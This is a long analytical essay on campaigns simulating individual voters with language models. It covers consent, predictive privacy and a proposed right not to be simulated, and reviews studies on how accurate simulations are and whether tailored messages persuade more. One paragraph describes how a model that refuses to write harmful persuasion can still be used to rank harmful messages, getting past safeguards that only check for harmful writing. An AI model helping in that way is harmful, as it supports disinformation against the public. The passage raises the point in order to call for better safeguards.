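Suppose a campaign builds a model of a voter, tests ten draft messages on it, and then sends her nothing. Some critics think the campaign has wronged her by modelling her without her consent, even though it has not manipulated her or made a promise that her neighbours should have heard. If they are right, sending her a true and useful message afterwards would not undo the wrong.

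Few of these critics write about campaigns. *AI Automatons* (Olteanu, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes a growing range of systems that imitate people. Some answer surveys in someone's place or anticipate what that person will do, and a simulation of a voter can do both.

### Rehearsing with a model of someone

One influential account of the problem grew out of chess models that Reid McIlroy-Young and other computer scientists had trained to predict individual players' moves. When they came to release the models, McIlroy-Young recalls in *Mimetic models*, they found no guidance on how to handle them and no established name for them. A player whose model became popular might start losing to opponents who had practised on it.

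*Mimetic Models* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022) defines a mimetic model as an algorithm trained on one person's data to simulate what that person would do in new situations. *Mimetic AI Systems* (Bukingolts, 2025) widens the definition to include models that adapt to examples supplied during use. The wider definition covers a chatbot with a voter's file in its instructions.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues distinguish four roles. The target is the person the model imitates, the creator builds the model, the operator uses it and the interactor interacts with it. In the council race, the woman is the target and a software supplier may be the creator. Campaign staff are the operators, and they are also the interactors unless a program writes the drafts and tries them on the model. Bukingolts calls an imitation "contained" when only the operator sees it. Nobody in the campaign mistakes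 the model for the woman, so the usual worry that deepfakes deceive their audience does not arise.

Other worries remain when someone uses a model to prepare for dealing with the real person. McIlroy-Young and colleagues imagine a job applicant who rehearses with a model of the interviewer. The applicant tries a boastful manner, then a modest one, and learns which facts to leave out. The applicant might also learn from the model that the interviewer likes baseball, owns two dogs and went through a difficult divorce. Some of this could help both sides, since the interviewer wants to hear about relevant experience. But the applicant may also learn how to make up for a lack of merit by exploiting the interviewer's tastes and emotions.

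People usually reveal something about themselves when they find out what moves someone else. The applicant who practises on a model reveals nothing to the person being modelled. A chess player with a model of an opponent can take back moves, or have a superhuman chess program search the model for weaknesses that no human would think to test. A campaign does something similar when it has one language model write drafts and another respond as the voter.

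McIlroy-Young and colleagues think the lack of consent is most obvious in dating. Rehearsing a first date with a model of the other person changes the nature of the date, even if the model used only public information. They compare this with asking the person's friend for advice, which seems less troubling, partly because the model may capture things that no friend would notice. They don't settle these questions, and they treat whether practising on a model works better than studying an opponent's old games as an open empirical question.

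### What exactly the woman could complain about

The woman might object that she has lost control over information about herself, that an inaccurate model misrepresents her, or that the campaign can now practise persuading her in private. Each complaint depends on different facts about the model.

| Complaint | If the model is accurate | If it is inaccurate | If nobody ever questions it |
|---|---|---|---|
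| **Lost control over information** | Strong, because staff learn things she never told them | Weaker, though the campaign has still put her records to a new use | Only the complaint about her records remains |
| **False representation** | Mostly disappears | Strong if staff believe the answers | Disappears, because there are no answers to believe |
| **A private place to practise** | Strong | Weak, because practice teaches staff little about her | Weak, though they could start at any time |

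She registered so that she could vote, and she signed the petition to help stop evictions. Helen Nissenbaum, one of the philosophers behind the hidden-influence view of manipulation, holds that passing on information is acceptable when it fits the norms of the setting in which people shared it. By that standard, the woman can object to the use of her petition signature even though it was public.

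The model may also supply facts that she never shared with anyone. Mühlhoff (2023) argues in *Predictive privacy* that it violates a person's predictive privacy to predict personal information about them, without their knowledge and against their will, from data on many other people. American retailers did this when they compared customers' shopping with that of earlier customers who had gone on to buy baby products, and could then identify some pregnancies before the customers' families knew.

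Suppose 1,000 tenants with records like the woman's agreed to answer a survey, and 600 of them said they wanted fewer newcomers in the city. The survey supports the claim that 60% of the group hold this opinion. A simulation that has to answer as one person may simply say that she wants fewer newcomers. If staff assume this of every such tenant, they will be wrong about 40% of them. Mühlhoff calls this step from a pattern in a group to a conclusion about one person the "prediction gap", and counts wrong predictions as violations too.

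The woman cannot prevent this by keeping her opinions to herself, because the other tenants have supplied the data. Even if all 1,000 gave proper consent, they could not consent for her. Mühlhoff therefore wants data protection to regulate both individual disclosures and "prediction power", the advantage in information that platform companies have over society.

But predictive privacy is a broad concept. A support score also estimates one voter's opinion from other people's interviews, so campaigns have been violating predictive privacy since they began using such scores. A canvasser who guesses that a tenant cares about rent is also relying on knowledge of other tenants. The complaint is more convincing for predictions about matters people have reason to keep private, such as health, than for obvious guesses about housing.

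An earlier version of Mühlhoff's definition required the prediction to lead to a decision that affected someone's well-being or freedom, but the 2023 version drops that condition. If staff question the simulation and then send the woman nothing, they have violated her predictive privacy under the 2023 definition but probably not under the earlier one. A simulation that consists of her file and an instruction to a chatbot predicts nothing until staff question it.

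The complaint about false representation is based on how little a voter's file contains. Brooke (2025), in *Clones in the Machine*, argues that digital cloning oversimplifies people and may perpetuate biases. The term "digital twin" adds to the problem by implying a close match. According to Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026), in *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor*, engineers use the term for models that receive continuous data from a physical system. A car dashboard fed by sensors meets that standard, but a detailed 3D model that never changes does not. A voter's file may also fall short, since it may go months without an update.

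Even on the loosest reading that Annoni and colleagues consider, a twin's answers should be recognisable as things the person might say, and ideally would endorse. The woman never sees the answers, so she can't endorse or correct them.

A fairly accurate model can misrepresent a voter more than a poor one, because people trust it more. Suppose campaign staff ask a model 20 questions about her. If it gets 18 right and they believe every answer, they end up with two false beliefs about her. If it gets ten right and they believe only one answer in ten, they end up with about one false belief. McIlroy-Young and colleagues make the same point about reputations, arguing that people blame a crude model's mistakes on the model but an accurate model's mistakes on the person.

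The objection to practising on a model of a voter also gets stronger as the model gets more accurate, but for a different reason. Staff who rehearse with an accurate model learn how to handle the voter herself, whereas with an inaccurate one they learn about the model, as happens when they revise a message until it exploits the model's errors. If they learn how to handle her and then send nothing, she is like a householder whose neighbour has built a copy of her front-door lock and learned to pick it. Even if he never comes to the door, she has reason to want the copy destroyed.

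### A right not to be simulated

Young (2026), in *"Hollow Pursuits" and the Right Not to Be Simulated*, gives the most direct answer to the question of what is wrong with a simulation that harms nobody. The paper uses episodes of *Star Trek* set partly in a room that generates lifelike simulations. In one story, the engineer Geordi La Forge has the computer simulate another engineer, Leah Brahms, from records that include her technical work. He wants help with a fault but becomes attached to the simulation. When the real Brahms visits the ship, she doesn't behave as he expects, and she is angry when she finds the program.

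La Forge was entitled to read Brahms's technical work, but Young argues that this did not entitle him to turn the information into something that responds as her: "Permission to know is not permission to instantiate". Surveillance lets people observe someone, and profiling lets them infer things about that person. A simulation also lets them interact with a stand-in while the real person is absent and has no say, which Young calls relational access. A canvasser who spent the afternoon questioning the simulated tenant might likewise arrive at the real tenant's door expecting her to behave like the simulation.

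Young proposes a moral right not to be modelled without consent, though good enough reasons can override it. To show that this right doesn't depend on harm, Young imagines someone who simulates another person once in private, deletes the simulation immediately and is never found out. Young thinks this may still infringe the person's authority over how their identity is used, though only weakly. Odanga Madung, a technology and human rights fellow at Harvard, similarly argues for a "right not to be generated". Madung gives the example of people using the chatbot Grok to undress others in pictures, and argues that making the image is a deeper violation than distributing it.

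Madung's example does not show that every simulation wrongs its target, because an intimate image is degrading in a way that a guess about a voter's opinion of rent caps is not. It is also hard to say what the person in Young's private case has lost. Young's argument is more persuasive when applied to campaigns, because Young says the claim gets stronger when a simulation lasts, when others can use it and when its user has much more power than its target.

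The claim is weaker, though, when the voter file contains little detail. Young gives people less protection against a character based on broad traits than against a convincing copy of themselves. If the woman's age, tenancy, voting record and petition also fit 40 other residents, the campaign may have little more than a general profile labelled with her name. The right clearly covers a simulation built from a two-hour interview, but the people in the Stanford experiment had agreed to be simulated.

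### When a digital duplicate would be permissible

The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm use the term "digital duplicate" for a partial recreation of a real person that can act without that person's direct control. They propose that making and using one is permissible when it meets five conditions:

1. The person gives informed consent to its creation and continuing use.
2. It has at least some positive value.
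3. Third parties know that they are dealing with a duplicate.
4. Someone takes appropriate steps to reduce the risks.
5. The situation does not call for the real person to be present.

The campaign's simulation fails the consent condition because nobody asked the woman. For her consent to be informed, she would have to know who was copying her and why, have the right to try the model before others used it, and be able to withdraw later. The condition about third parties doesn't protect her, because it covers people who talk to the duplicate, and the staff already know that it is a simulation. The risk condition is hard for any operator to meet, since anyone who obtains the files can copy them.

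Danaher and Nyholm present these five conditions as jointly sufficient for a duplicate to be permissible, but not as necessary, so a duplicate that fails one may still be permissible for some other reason. Critics therefore cannot show that the campaign acted wrongly just by pointing out that it lacked consent. They also need an argument, such as Young's, that consent is necessary here.

Nyholm also co-wrote *Ethics of 'digital duplicates' or AI simulations of real people* (Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, 2026), an attempt by 23 authors to find common ground. It grew out of a meeting of experts in Singapore in September 2025. The preprint, *Beyond Deepfakes* (2025), had "an International Ethical Consensus" in its subtitle, while the published version has the more cautious "towards an international consensus". Hurshman and colleagues base their framework on harm and proportionality, supported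 by information permission, transparency, authenticity and appropriate access. The weight of each can vary between areas such as medicine and entertainment.

A campaign could try to satisfy this framework by keeping the model secure, limiting who may use it and deleting it after the election. These steps would answer much of the complaint about how campaigns handle such models, but they would not satisfy Young, who holds that even a harmless simulation may need the person's permission.

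Brooke recommends dynamic consent, in which people can change their permission over time. In a campaign, most of the people who agreed would probably be supporters, while the undecided voters whom staff most wanted to simulate would ignore the request. The campaign could also use the supporters' data to help predict people who had not agreed, which is the problem Mühlhoff raises.

### Imagining other people

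The strongest objection to this view is that people model one another all the time. Employees imagine how a manager will react before they ask for a pay rise, and canvassers guess what a voter will say before they knock. Nobody thinks the manager or the voter has to consent first. If rehearsing a conversation in one's head is innocent, it isn't obvious why rehearsing it on a computer should be wrong.

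Young replies that imagination stays in the mind, whereas a simulation exists outside it and can respond. But a volunteer who plays the woman in a training exercise can respond too. Before televised debates, candidates practise against an aide who plays their opponent, and few people think this is wrong. The opponent has entered a contest and can prepare in the same way, which the woman can't usefully do. Even so, the example shows that a rehearsal isn't wrong just because it takes place outside the mind.

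The scale of simulation is new, but it matters more to the harm to democracy than to the wrong done to the woman. A campaign could test ten drafts on models of 200,000 voters, or two million rehearsals, whereas a volunteer might manage a few dozen in an evening. People used to have some protection because studying them took effort. But the woman's complaint would be no weaker if she were the only voter the campaign had modelled, and being singled out might feel worse.

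A model of a voter can also outlast the election, while a canvasser's impression of her fades. Campaigns have long kept written notes, though, and those last too. Durability is a good reason to require deletion, but a campaign could meet the objection by deleting each model overnight.

A bigger difference is that a model can be transferred. The canvasser can describe the woman to a colleague but cannot hand over the ability to predict her. A campaign could pass a model of her to another party or sell it to her landlord. The landlord could learn from an ordinary file only what somebody had recorded, but could use the model to predict her answer to a question nobody had put to her, such as how large a rent rise she would accept before moving out.

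This also limits the comparison with imagination. People who imagine a neighbour draw on what they already know or suspect, but a good model can reveal something new by combining her records with patterns from millions of other people. A model that only repeats the staff's assumptions about tenants is much closer to ordinary guesswork, so the objection from imagination largely succeeds in that case.

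A commercial or political purpose does not distinguish simulating people from imagining them, since salespeople and barristers also imagine people in order to influence them. But the purpose does affect how much justification the modeller needs. The woman has more reason to excuse a friend who simulates her taste to choose a birthday present she will like than a campaign that simulates her to win her vote.

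### Invented voters

Most of these complaints don't apply if the campaign uses a synthetic population only to choose one message for all tenants. No simulated voter stands for the woman, so the campaign has not misrepresented her or practised its messages on a model of her.

The distinction between simulating a real voter and simulating an invented one is weaker than it looks. If the instruction to the chatbot contains, apart from the woman's name, only her age, tenancy, voting record and petition, staff could delete the name. The chatbot would then simulate an invented tenant and give much the same answers. If staff looked up the real voters who matched that tenant and texted them the message the simulation rated highest, the woman would receive the same text as before.

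The voter could still object that the campaign had guessed her opinions from other people's data, since this can violate her predictive privacy even if no model identifies her by name. She could also say that the campaign had, in effect, practised on her. Critics who care about what the campaign can do to her should therefore ask whether it connects the results to individuals, as well as whether it says the simulated voter represents a real person.

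Real people may also object to the invented people based on them. Bukingolts discusses "proxy figures", which combine characteristics of one or more identifiable people, such as the artists behind the style of Studio Ghibli's films. An invented tenant built from detailed interviews with three real tenants would be similar, and one of them might recognise her own story. An invented tenant based on citywide statistics would not expose anyone in this way, but if the model made all such tenants hostile to newcomers, it would misrepresent tenants as a group.

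## Can a simulation predict how a particular person will respond?

Three arguments depend on a simulation that predicts a particular voter well: the objection that a campaign takes part of her decision away from her, the objection that staff can practise on her in private, and the defenders' hope that simulation will bring voters more relevant messages. Other objections hold even if the model is useless, because a campaign can show that it doesn't care whether it gives her good reasons, or infringe Young's right not to be simulated, without learning anything true about her. The harm to democracy requires only moderate accuracy, because a campaign that makes private promises to tenants and homeowners just has to guess what each group likes.

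A simulation may accurately predict an opinion a voter already holds, such as whether she favours a rent cap. It may predict which of ten messages raises support most on average. Or it may predict that a message about the rent cap will move her more than it would move her neighbour. Tailoring messages to individuals requires the third kind of prediction, and a model can be accurate at the first two without being accurate at the third.

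### Opinions people already hold

The often-quoted figure of 85% comes from a Stanford interview study, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). The simulations matched 68.85% of participants' answers on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and backgrounds. When participants took the survey twice, their own answers matched 81.25% of the time, and dividing the first percentage by the second gives about 85%.

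This ratio overstates how well a simulation predicts individuals, because a method that knows nothing about them also scores well on it. In a revised version of the study, which uses a much newer model (Claude Opus 5.5), always guessing the most common answer to each question was right 59.3% of the time. Participants repeated 79.5% of their answers, so this guess would score 75% on the scale that produced the 85%. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between 59.3% and 79.5% each simulation closes.

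| Method | Matching answers | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess the commonest answer | 59.3% | 0% |
| Simulate from demographics | 60.4% | 5% |
| Simulate from the interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Simulate from the interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
| Ask the same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The best simulations clearly capture something about the individuals they imitate. But the campaign's file on the woman who rents her flat most resembles the data behind the demographic simulation, which was barely more accurate than always guessing the most common answer, even though its data included political ideology. This fits the sceptics' prediction that a simulation built from ordinary campaign data will add little.

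The averages also combine questions on which accuracy varied widely. In the original analysis, which used the older model GPT-4o, the interview simulations matched 97% of participants on marital status and 77% on how they had voted in 2016. They matched only 44% on whether the government spends too much or too little on highways and bridges, which a council candidate would probably want to know.

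The interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. For example, the model could infer that a full-time student was unlikely to have a supervisor at work. Park and colleagues removed 27 questions that were too similar to the interviewer's. They also found that a campaign would not need the full two hours, because accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1% when they deleted a random 80% of each transcript.

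The richer data did not improve predictions of behaviour when money was at stake. Participants played five economic games, including one in which a player decides how much of a sum to share with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, predicting that everyone would make the average choice gave an error of 0.28. The simulations' errors ranged from 0.27 to 0.29 whatever data they used, while people's own choices differed by 0.21 when they played again two weeks later. The simulated players also came closer than the real ones to maximising their earnings. Campaigns care about behaviour such as donating and voting, so a simulation that reproduces someone's survey answers may be less useful to them than its score suggests.

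Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) obtained much weaker results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They ran 19 new studies with people who had already answered over 500 questions about their personality, finances, reasoning and background, and had a language model predict each person's responses. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article or apply for a job. They measured accuracy as 1 minus the average error divided by the scale's range, so an error of one point on a seven-point scale gives 0.833.

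| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with real responses |
|---|---|---|
| None, answering at random | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None, using the language model | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The 500 answers did not significantly improve accuracy over 14 demographic facts. They did improve the correlation, which measures how well the predictions match the pattern of who gives higher and lower answers. Suppose two people with the same demographics rate something 2 and 4, and the demographic simulation predicts 3 for both. A richer simulation that predicts 3 and 5 is still off by one point for each person, but it puts them in the right order. A campaign that only wants to rank voters could use that. Still, a correlation of 0.20 means the predictions and the real responses share only 4% of their variance.

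Park and colleagues report far higher correlations than Peng and colleagues, partly because they calculate them differently. Park and colleagues compare each person's simulated and real answers across questions. A model that gives everybody the most common answers can do well on this measure, since most people agree with most of those answers. Peng and colleagues compare simulated and real answers to each question across people, so a model that gives everyone the same answer scores zero.

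In the original Stanford analysis, the average correlation within a person was 0.66 for the economic games, but the correlation across people ranged from 0.03 to 0.12, depending on the game. For personality, the figures were 0.78 within a person and 0.35 to 0.68 across people. A campaign deciding which of 200,000 voters should get the rent-cap message needs the comparison across people.

The kind of question probably matters too. The Stanford team predicted survey answers partly from other answers to the same survey, which they describe as "like predicting like". Peng and colleagues gave their participants new tasks, and a newly written campaign message is more like a new task. They also tried several newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the best correlation from any version was only 0.23.

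Both teams' results deserve some caution. Three of the Stanford researchers later co-founded Simile, which develops simulations of human behaviour, though they had already designed the study and collected the data. Peng and colleagues used one large set of questionnaires, and a different kind of personal data might work better.

Evidence from outside the United States falls between the two. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, used a panel of repeatedly surveyed Dutch households. They built simulations from each person's background and pre-2023 answers, then compared the predictions with that person's later answers. In one of their two tests, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of answers with no information about the person, 50.7% with 34 background facts, and 53.1% when it could also look up relevant earlier answers. The best result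 with any model was 53.6%.

The simulations of the Dutch panel did better on questions that most people answer the same way, and on people whose answers follow a common pattern. They did worst on subjective questions and on unusual people. A campaign would therefore learn least from simulating an individual in the cases where the simulations were most reliable.

### People who are too alike and too consistent

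In the study by Peng and colleagues, simulated answers varied less than real ones for 154 of the 164 outcomes. Answers from the full simulations were closer to those of a language model given no information about the person than to the person's own, and closer still to those of a simulation given only the person's demographics. The woman's simulation might therefore answer much like a typical 34-year-old tenant, even if staff gave the model a long account of what makes her different.

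Park and colleagues found the same problem in their demographic simulations, which agreed with a generic simulation on 75% of questions but with the real person on only 61%. When they added the person's interview and survey answers, agreement with the generic simulation fell to 64% and agreement with the person rose to 73%. So stereotyping can be avoided, but here this took information that people had volunteered over several hours.

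Even in the most detailed simulations, opinions followed ideology too closely. In the real sample, people's attitudes had an average correlation of 0.26 with their political ideology, compared with 0.57 in simulations based on demographics and 0.38 in those based on interviews and survey answers. Real voters more often combine views that supposedly don't belong together. The tenant, for instance, might want a rent cap and also oppose new building. A simulation that leaves out such combinations makes her look less open to persuasion by the other side than she is, or omits the one issue on which that side could persuade her.

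Other errors are systematic. Peng and colleagues found that their simulations' answers showed more trust in other people, more willingness to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare, and less objection to targeted advertising than the real participants' answers did. The simulations were also less accurate on topics where one answer is more socially acceptable, and tended to give that answer. A campaign that asked simulated tenants whether they resent newcomers might find much less resentment than it would among real tenants.

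In Peng and colleagues' study, simulations were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. In the revised Stanford study, using interviews and survey answers narrowed the gaps by education and income until they were no larger than the gaps in how consistently people themselves answered. Without such data, a candidate who relied on simulated voters could understand wealthy graduates better than the poorer tenants the rent cap is supposed to help.

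Developers can reduce some of these distortions by fine-tuning a model on real people's answers. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, drew on a dataset of 2.9 million individual responses from about 400,000 participants in 210 past experiments. They report that fine-tuning brought the model's predictions for studies it had not seen 36% closer to the distribution of real answers. This makes a simulated population more realistic but does not necessarily improve predictions about each person.

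Fine-tuning can also make a model less useful for tailoring messages. When Park and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model on their participants' data, its error in the economic games fell to 0.24, but largely because it gave nearly everybody the same answer.

### Which message works on average

Language models do much better at predicting which message will have the larger effect across a population. Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues tested this in a 2026 *Nature* study, using 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 experimental effects and 119,330 participants. For each experiment, they had GPT-4 simulate the responses of many different Americans to each version of the material. The predicted effect was the difference between the simulated responses to the versions, which is the calculation campaign staff would need to make.

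The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier working paper from the same project by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, gives a correlation of 0.85 for a slightly different set of 476 effects. The correlation stayed high for studies not yet published when the model's training data ended, so the model was not simply reproducing published results.

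A correlation of 0.85 across such varied experiments probably overstates how well the model could rank a campaign's drafts. Some of the experiments had large effects and others had small ones, and telling the two apart raises the model's correlation. The drafts for one race all have the same purpose, and their effects may differ very little. If the real effects in a varied collection have a standard deviation of 10 points and the model's errors have a standard deviation of 6.2, the correlation is 0.85. If the model makes errors of the same size on ten drafts whose effects have a standard deviation of only 3 points, the correlation falls to about 0.44.

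Ashokkumar and colleagues found weaker results in a situation more like this one. They also examined 15 megastudies, which compare many interventions with the same purpose, covering 606 effects in all. The correlations were lower than for the 70 experiments, but similar to those for pooled expert forecasts. A campaign might therefore get predictions about as accurate as those from a group of experts, for much less money.

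The model was worse at predicting the size of the effects. Steve Bickley, an economics researcher at Queensland University of Technology, writes in an article about the study that GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. Doubling every prediction leaves the ranking unchanged, so the campaign would still choose the same message. But it would expect twice the benefit, and might spend money on a message that wasn't worth sending.

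The overestimates in the revised Stanford study were larger. Park and colleagues had their simulations take part in five experiments, and the typical effect was 4.9 times too large even with interviews and survey answers, and 8.2 times too large with demographics alone. This is partly because simulated people are too alike. To report an effect, researchers often divide the difference between two groups by the standard deviation of the answers, so too little variation makes the same difference look bigger. A newer model did not help here either, as Claude Opus 5.5 inflated effects more than the older GPT-4o had.

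One of the five experiments had almost no effect on real people. Simulations based on demographics showed a clear positive effect, and those based on survey answers showed a clear negative one. Simulations that included the interview correctly showed no reliable effect. Campaign messages usually have small effects, so this case is more relevant to a campaign than the other four, where the real effect was easy to detect.

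Models may also reproduce well-known results because those results appear in their training data. Peng and colleagues tested the default effect, people's tendency to stay with the option already selected. Their simulations showed a strong default effect in a classic version of the experiment, but not in a new one. A campaign that tests its simulations on famous advertisements may therefore overestimate how well they will work on its own advertisements.

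A model that can rank messages can also rank harmful ones. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify the social media posts most likely to make people less willing to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley points out that a model may refuse to write anti-vaccination messages but still help someone find the most effective ones in an existing set. Similarly, a campaign could write ten misleading attacks on an opponent and use the model only to choose among them. Safeguards designed to detect harmful writing would miss this, because the model writes nothing harmful and the request resembles an ordinary opinion survey. Bickley therefore suggests also having safeguards against ranking and targeting harmful messages.

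### Which message works for whom

A campaign gains from tailoring messages only if it can predict how their effects differ from person to person, and this is where the evidence for simulation is weakest. In a working paper, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues tested GPT-4 on a simpler problem, predicting how an effect would differ between groups. The correlation between predicted and measured differences was 0.16 for ethnicity, but −0.01 for gender and −0.03 for political party, which is no better than guessing.

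These raw correlations somewhat understate how good the predictions are, because experiments measure differences between groups imprecisely. When researchers compare the effect in two equal halves of a sample, the standard error of the difference is twice that of the overall effect. This random error pulls the correlation towards zero even if the predictions are good. An analyst can correct for it by dividing the raw correlation by the square root of the share of the measured variation that is real. If that share were a quarter, the correlation for ethnicity would double to 0.32, but those for gender and party would still be close to zero.

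According to Bickley, the *Nature* version found that GPT-4 performed well across demographic groups overall, with some differences in accuracy that favoured white and Republican samples. But a model can be accurate about each group without predicting which group a message suits better. Suppose a message raises support by 2.0 points among tenants and 2.4 points among homeowners, and the model predicts 2.2 for both. Each prediction is off by only 0.2 points, but together they don't show that the message works better among homeowners.

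Other work supports this. *The AI interviewer* describes a study by Cui and colleagues, who used GPT-4 to repeat 154 psychology experiments. The model reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, which are cases where one factor changes the effect of another. The interactions were of many kinds, so the figure is little evidence about voters in particular. But a message having different effects on different people is also an interaction, and there is no obvious reason to expect it to be easy to simulate.

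The groups in these tests are broad, and a model given a lot of information about one person might do better. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins* (Han, Devkota and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing this, using data from 301 young American smokers who had each rated ten messages about quitting. Each simulation received seven of a person's ratings and facts such as their age, smoking habits and motivation to quit, then predicted the other three ratings.

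The best simulations predicted a person's exact rating on a five-point scale 45 to 49% of the time, depending on whether the question was about the message's content, its help with cravings or its help with quitting. Language models without the person's earlier ratings were right at most 39% of the time, and conventional statistical models at most 38%. When the researchers reduced the scale to negative, neutral and positive, the simulations were right 66 to 75% of the time.

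This is evidence that a person's past reactions help to predict their later ones, but not all of the improvement would be useful for tailoring. If one smoker gives almost every message a 5 and another gives almost every message a 2, a program that repeats each person's usual rating will be right most of the time, but it can't identify which message either of them should get. The study does not separate learning how generously someone rates from learning which messages suit that person. In its practical test of choosing messages, the models' top picks had higher average ratings than random ones, which again concerns what works in general.

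Ratings also record only opinions, and a smoker can rate a message very helpful and keep smoking. Han, Devkota and colleagues acknowledge that perceived effectiveness may not capture changes in behaviour. A campaign would usually have even less data on each person, since few voters have rated seven of its messages.

The selection formula converts these correlations into votes. The correlation of 0.85 for average effects is slightly higher than the 0.8 in the earlier example, although it would be lower for a set of similar drafts. The highest raw correlation for differences between groups, 0.16, is close to the example's pessimistic value of 0.15.

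If a campaign had 20 messages to choose from and personal differences in response had a spread of one point, which is a generous assumption, tailoring at that accuracy would add about 0.03 percentage points to the gain from the best single message. That is about 300 votes per million recipients, without allowing for the much smaller effects that messages have outside surveys. With the correlations for gender or party, tailoring would add nothing.

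A simulation built from an interview might predict personal differences better than these group results suggest, since interviews helped the Stanford team predict opinions. To test whether interviews also help predict responses to messages, researchers could randomly assign people to receive either the message their own simulation ranks highest or the message that works best on average.

### A test on the 2026 Senate elections

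Most tests of simulated voters use elections and surveys that may be in the model's training data. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* avoids this problem by reporting forecasts made five weeks before the vote. It found that the synthetic polls did not beat the real surveys, but Verasight sells surveys of real people and so has a commercial interest in that result. Its researchers created 1,000 simulated voters for each of 14 competitive states. They matched the underlying population to the 2024 election results and recent figures on party identification, then used a version of GPT-6 to estimate how each simulated voter would vote.

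The forecasts missed the margin between the two main candidates by 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for averages of real polls from the same day. Both figures are root-mean-square errors, which count large misses more heavily than small ones. The simulations got nine of the 14 winners right and the polls got ten. Both overestimated the Republicans' margin, by an average of 5.7 points for the simulations and 3.8 for the polls. Correcting for this bias in hindsight would have reduced the errors to about 6.0 and 5.1 points, so the bias explains only part of each error.

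This is a respectable result for a method that interviewed nobody, but 14 races are too few to settle how the two methods compare in general. It also tests vote totals, in which individual errors can cancel out. Elections should suit simulation fairly well because party loyalty is a strong predictor of how people vote. Verasight notes that the simulated voters of Argyle and colleagues matched the real respondents' choices about 90% of the time in past presidential elections.

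A campaign also could not rely on a standard correction for political bias. DAPLab, a Columbia University research group that worked on the study by Peng and colleagues, reports that richer descriptions of people made simulated answers more progressive. Verasight's forecasts leaned Republican, and the revised Stanford study found almost no partisan lean. The direction of the bias seems to depend on the model, the questions and how researchers describe the voters, so a campaign would have to measure it with real people each time.

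Verasight's simulations usually got the direction of differences between groups right but understated their size. The largest errors were among young people, independents who lean towards neither party, and people who had not voted in 2024. A campaign already knows roughly how loyal partisans will vote, so good predictions about these three groups would be more useful to it.

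## Does fitting a message to the person make it more persuasive?

Some critics say that a campaign that tailors its messages takes part of a voter's decision away from her. This objection holds only if the message the software picks for the woman in the housing example persuades her noticeably more than the one the campaign would otherwise have sent to everyone. On the deflationary view, any extra effect will be a fraction of a percentage point and will soon fade.

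The measured benefit of tailoring depends on what an experiment compares the tailored message with. Suppose a general message raises a voter's support for a rent cap by 5 points, one tailored to her raises it by 5.4, and one tailored to somebody quite different raises it by 3. The message tailored to her beats no message by 5.4 points, the mismatched message by 2.4 and the general message by 0.4. A researcher could truthfully report any of these numbers, but only the 0.4 measures what a campaign gains by tailoring.

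### Early experiments with ads and written messages

Ben Tappin and colleagues ran the experiment that most resembles a campaign choosing among its drafts. MIT News describes it in *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. The researchers began in 2022 with over 23,000 people. Some watched one of many video ads about an immigration bill or a universal basic income, and others read only basic information about the policy. The researchers trained a machine-learning model on the responses, then recruited over 5,000 new people. Each new participant was shown basic information, a random ad, the ad that had done best overall, or the ad the model picked for someone with their traits.

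Picking the ad by a single trait, such as party affiliation, was 70% more effective than showing everybody the best ad. Adding traits such as ideology, age and moral values, up to four in total, brought no further gain. The gain varied a lot between the two policies, and it was smaller in a second experiment about a less common kind of campaign.

This is the strongest evidence that tailoring works, but it also weakens the case for simulating individual voters. People did respond differently to the same ads, but party alone captured as much of the difference as the model could use, and a campaign usually knows or can guess a voter's party without simulating her. The 70% gain is also relative to the effect of the best single ad, so if that ad moves support by 1 point, choosing ads by party adds 0.7 points.

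Tappin's team chose among finished ads, but a language model can write a new message for each reader. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested this with GPT-4 in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. Their American participants, who leaned Democratic, reported their traits, and the model wrote each one a message on one of four issues. Messages fitted to the reader's real traits raised agreement by 4.83 points on average, compared with 3.12 for messages fitted to the wrong traits and 6.20 for a general message.

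The gap between the fitted and the general messages could be due to chance. But on sanctions against China, the fitted messages did clearly worse, at 7.29 points compared with 11.94 for the general ones. Fitting a message to nine traits worked no better than fitting it to one. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best argument for a policy may depend little on who is reading it. GPT-4 may also have represented different groups' beliefs inaccurately, or produced stereotyped messages that put readers off. Hackenburg and Margetts agreed with other researchers who warned against treating the result as final, and wrote in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) that they expected future experiments to find some advantage to fitted messages.

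Other results from the same year looked much more favorable to tailoring. Matz and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, ran studies with 1,788 people in total. In one, participants read messages that ChatGPT had written to suit liberals or conservatives, and found those matching their ideology more persuasive. With each standard deviation increase in liberalism, participants were willing to give about $2 more, out of $100, to a politician who used the liberal messages instead of the conservative ones.

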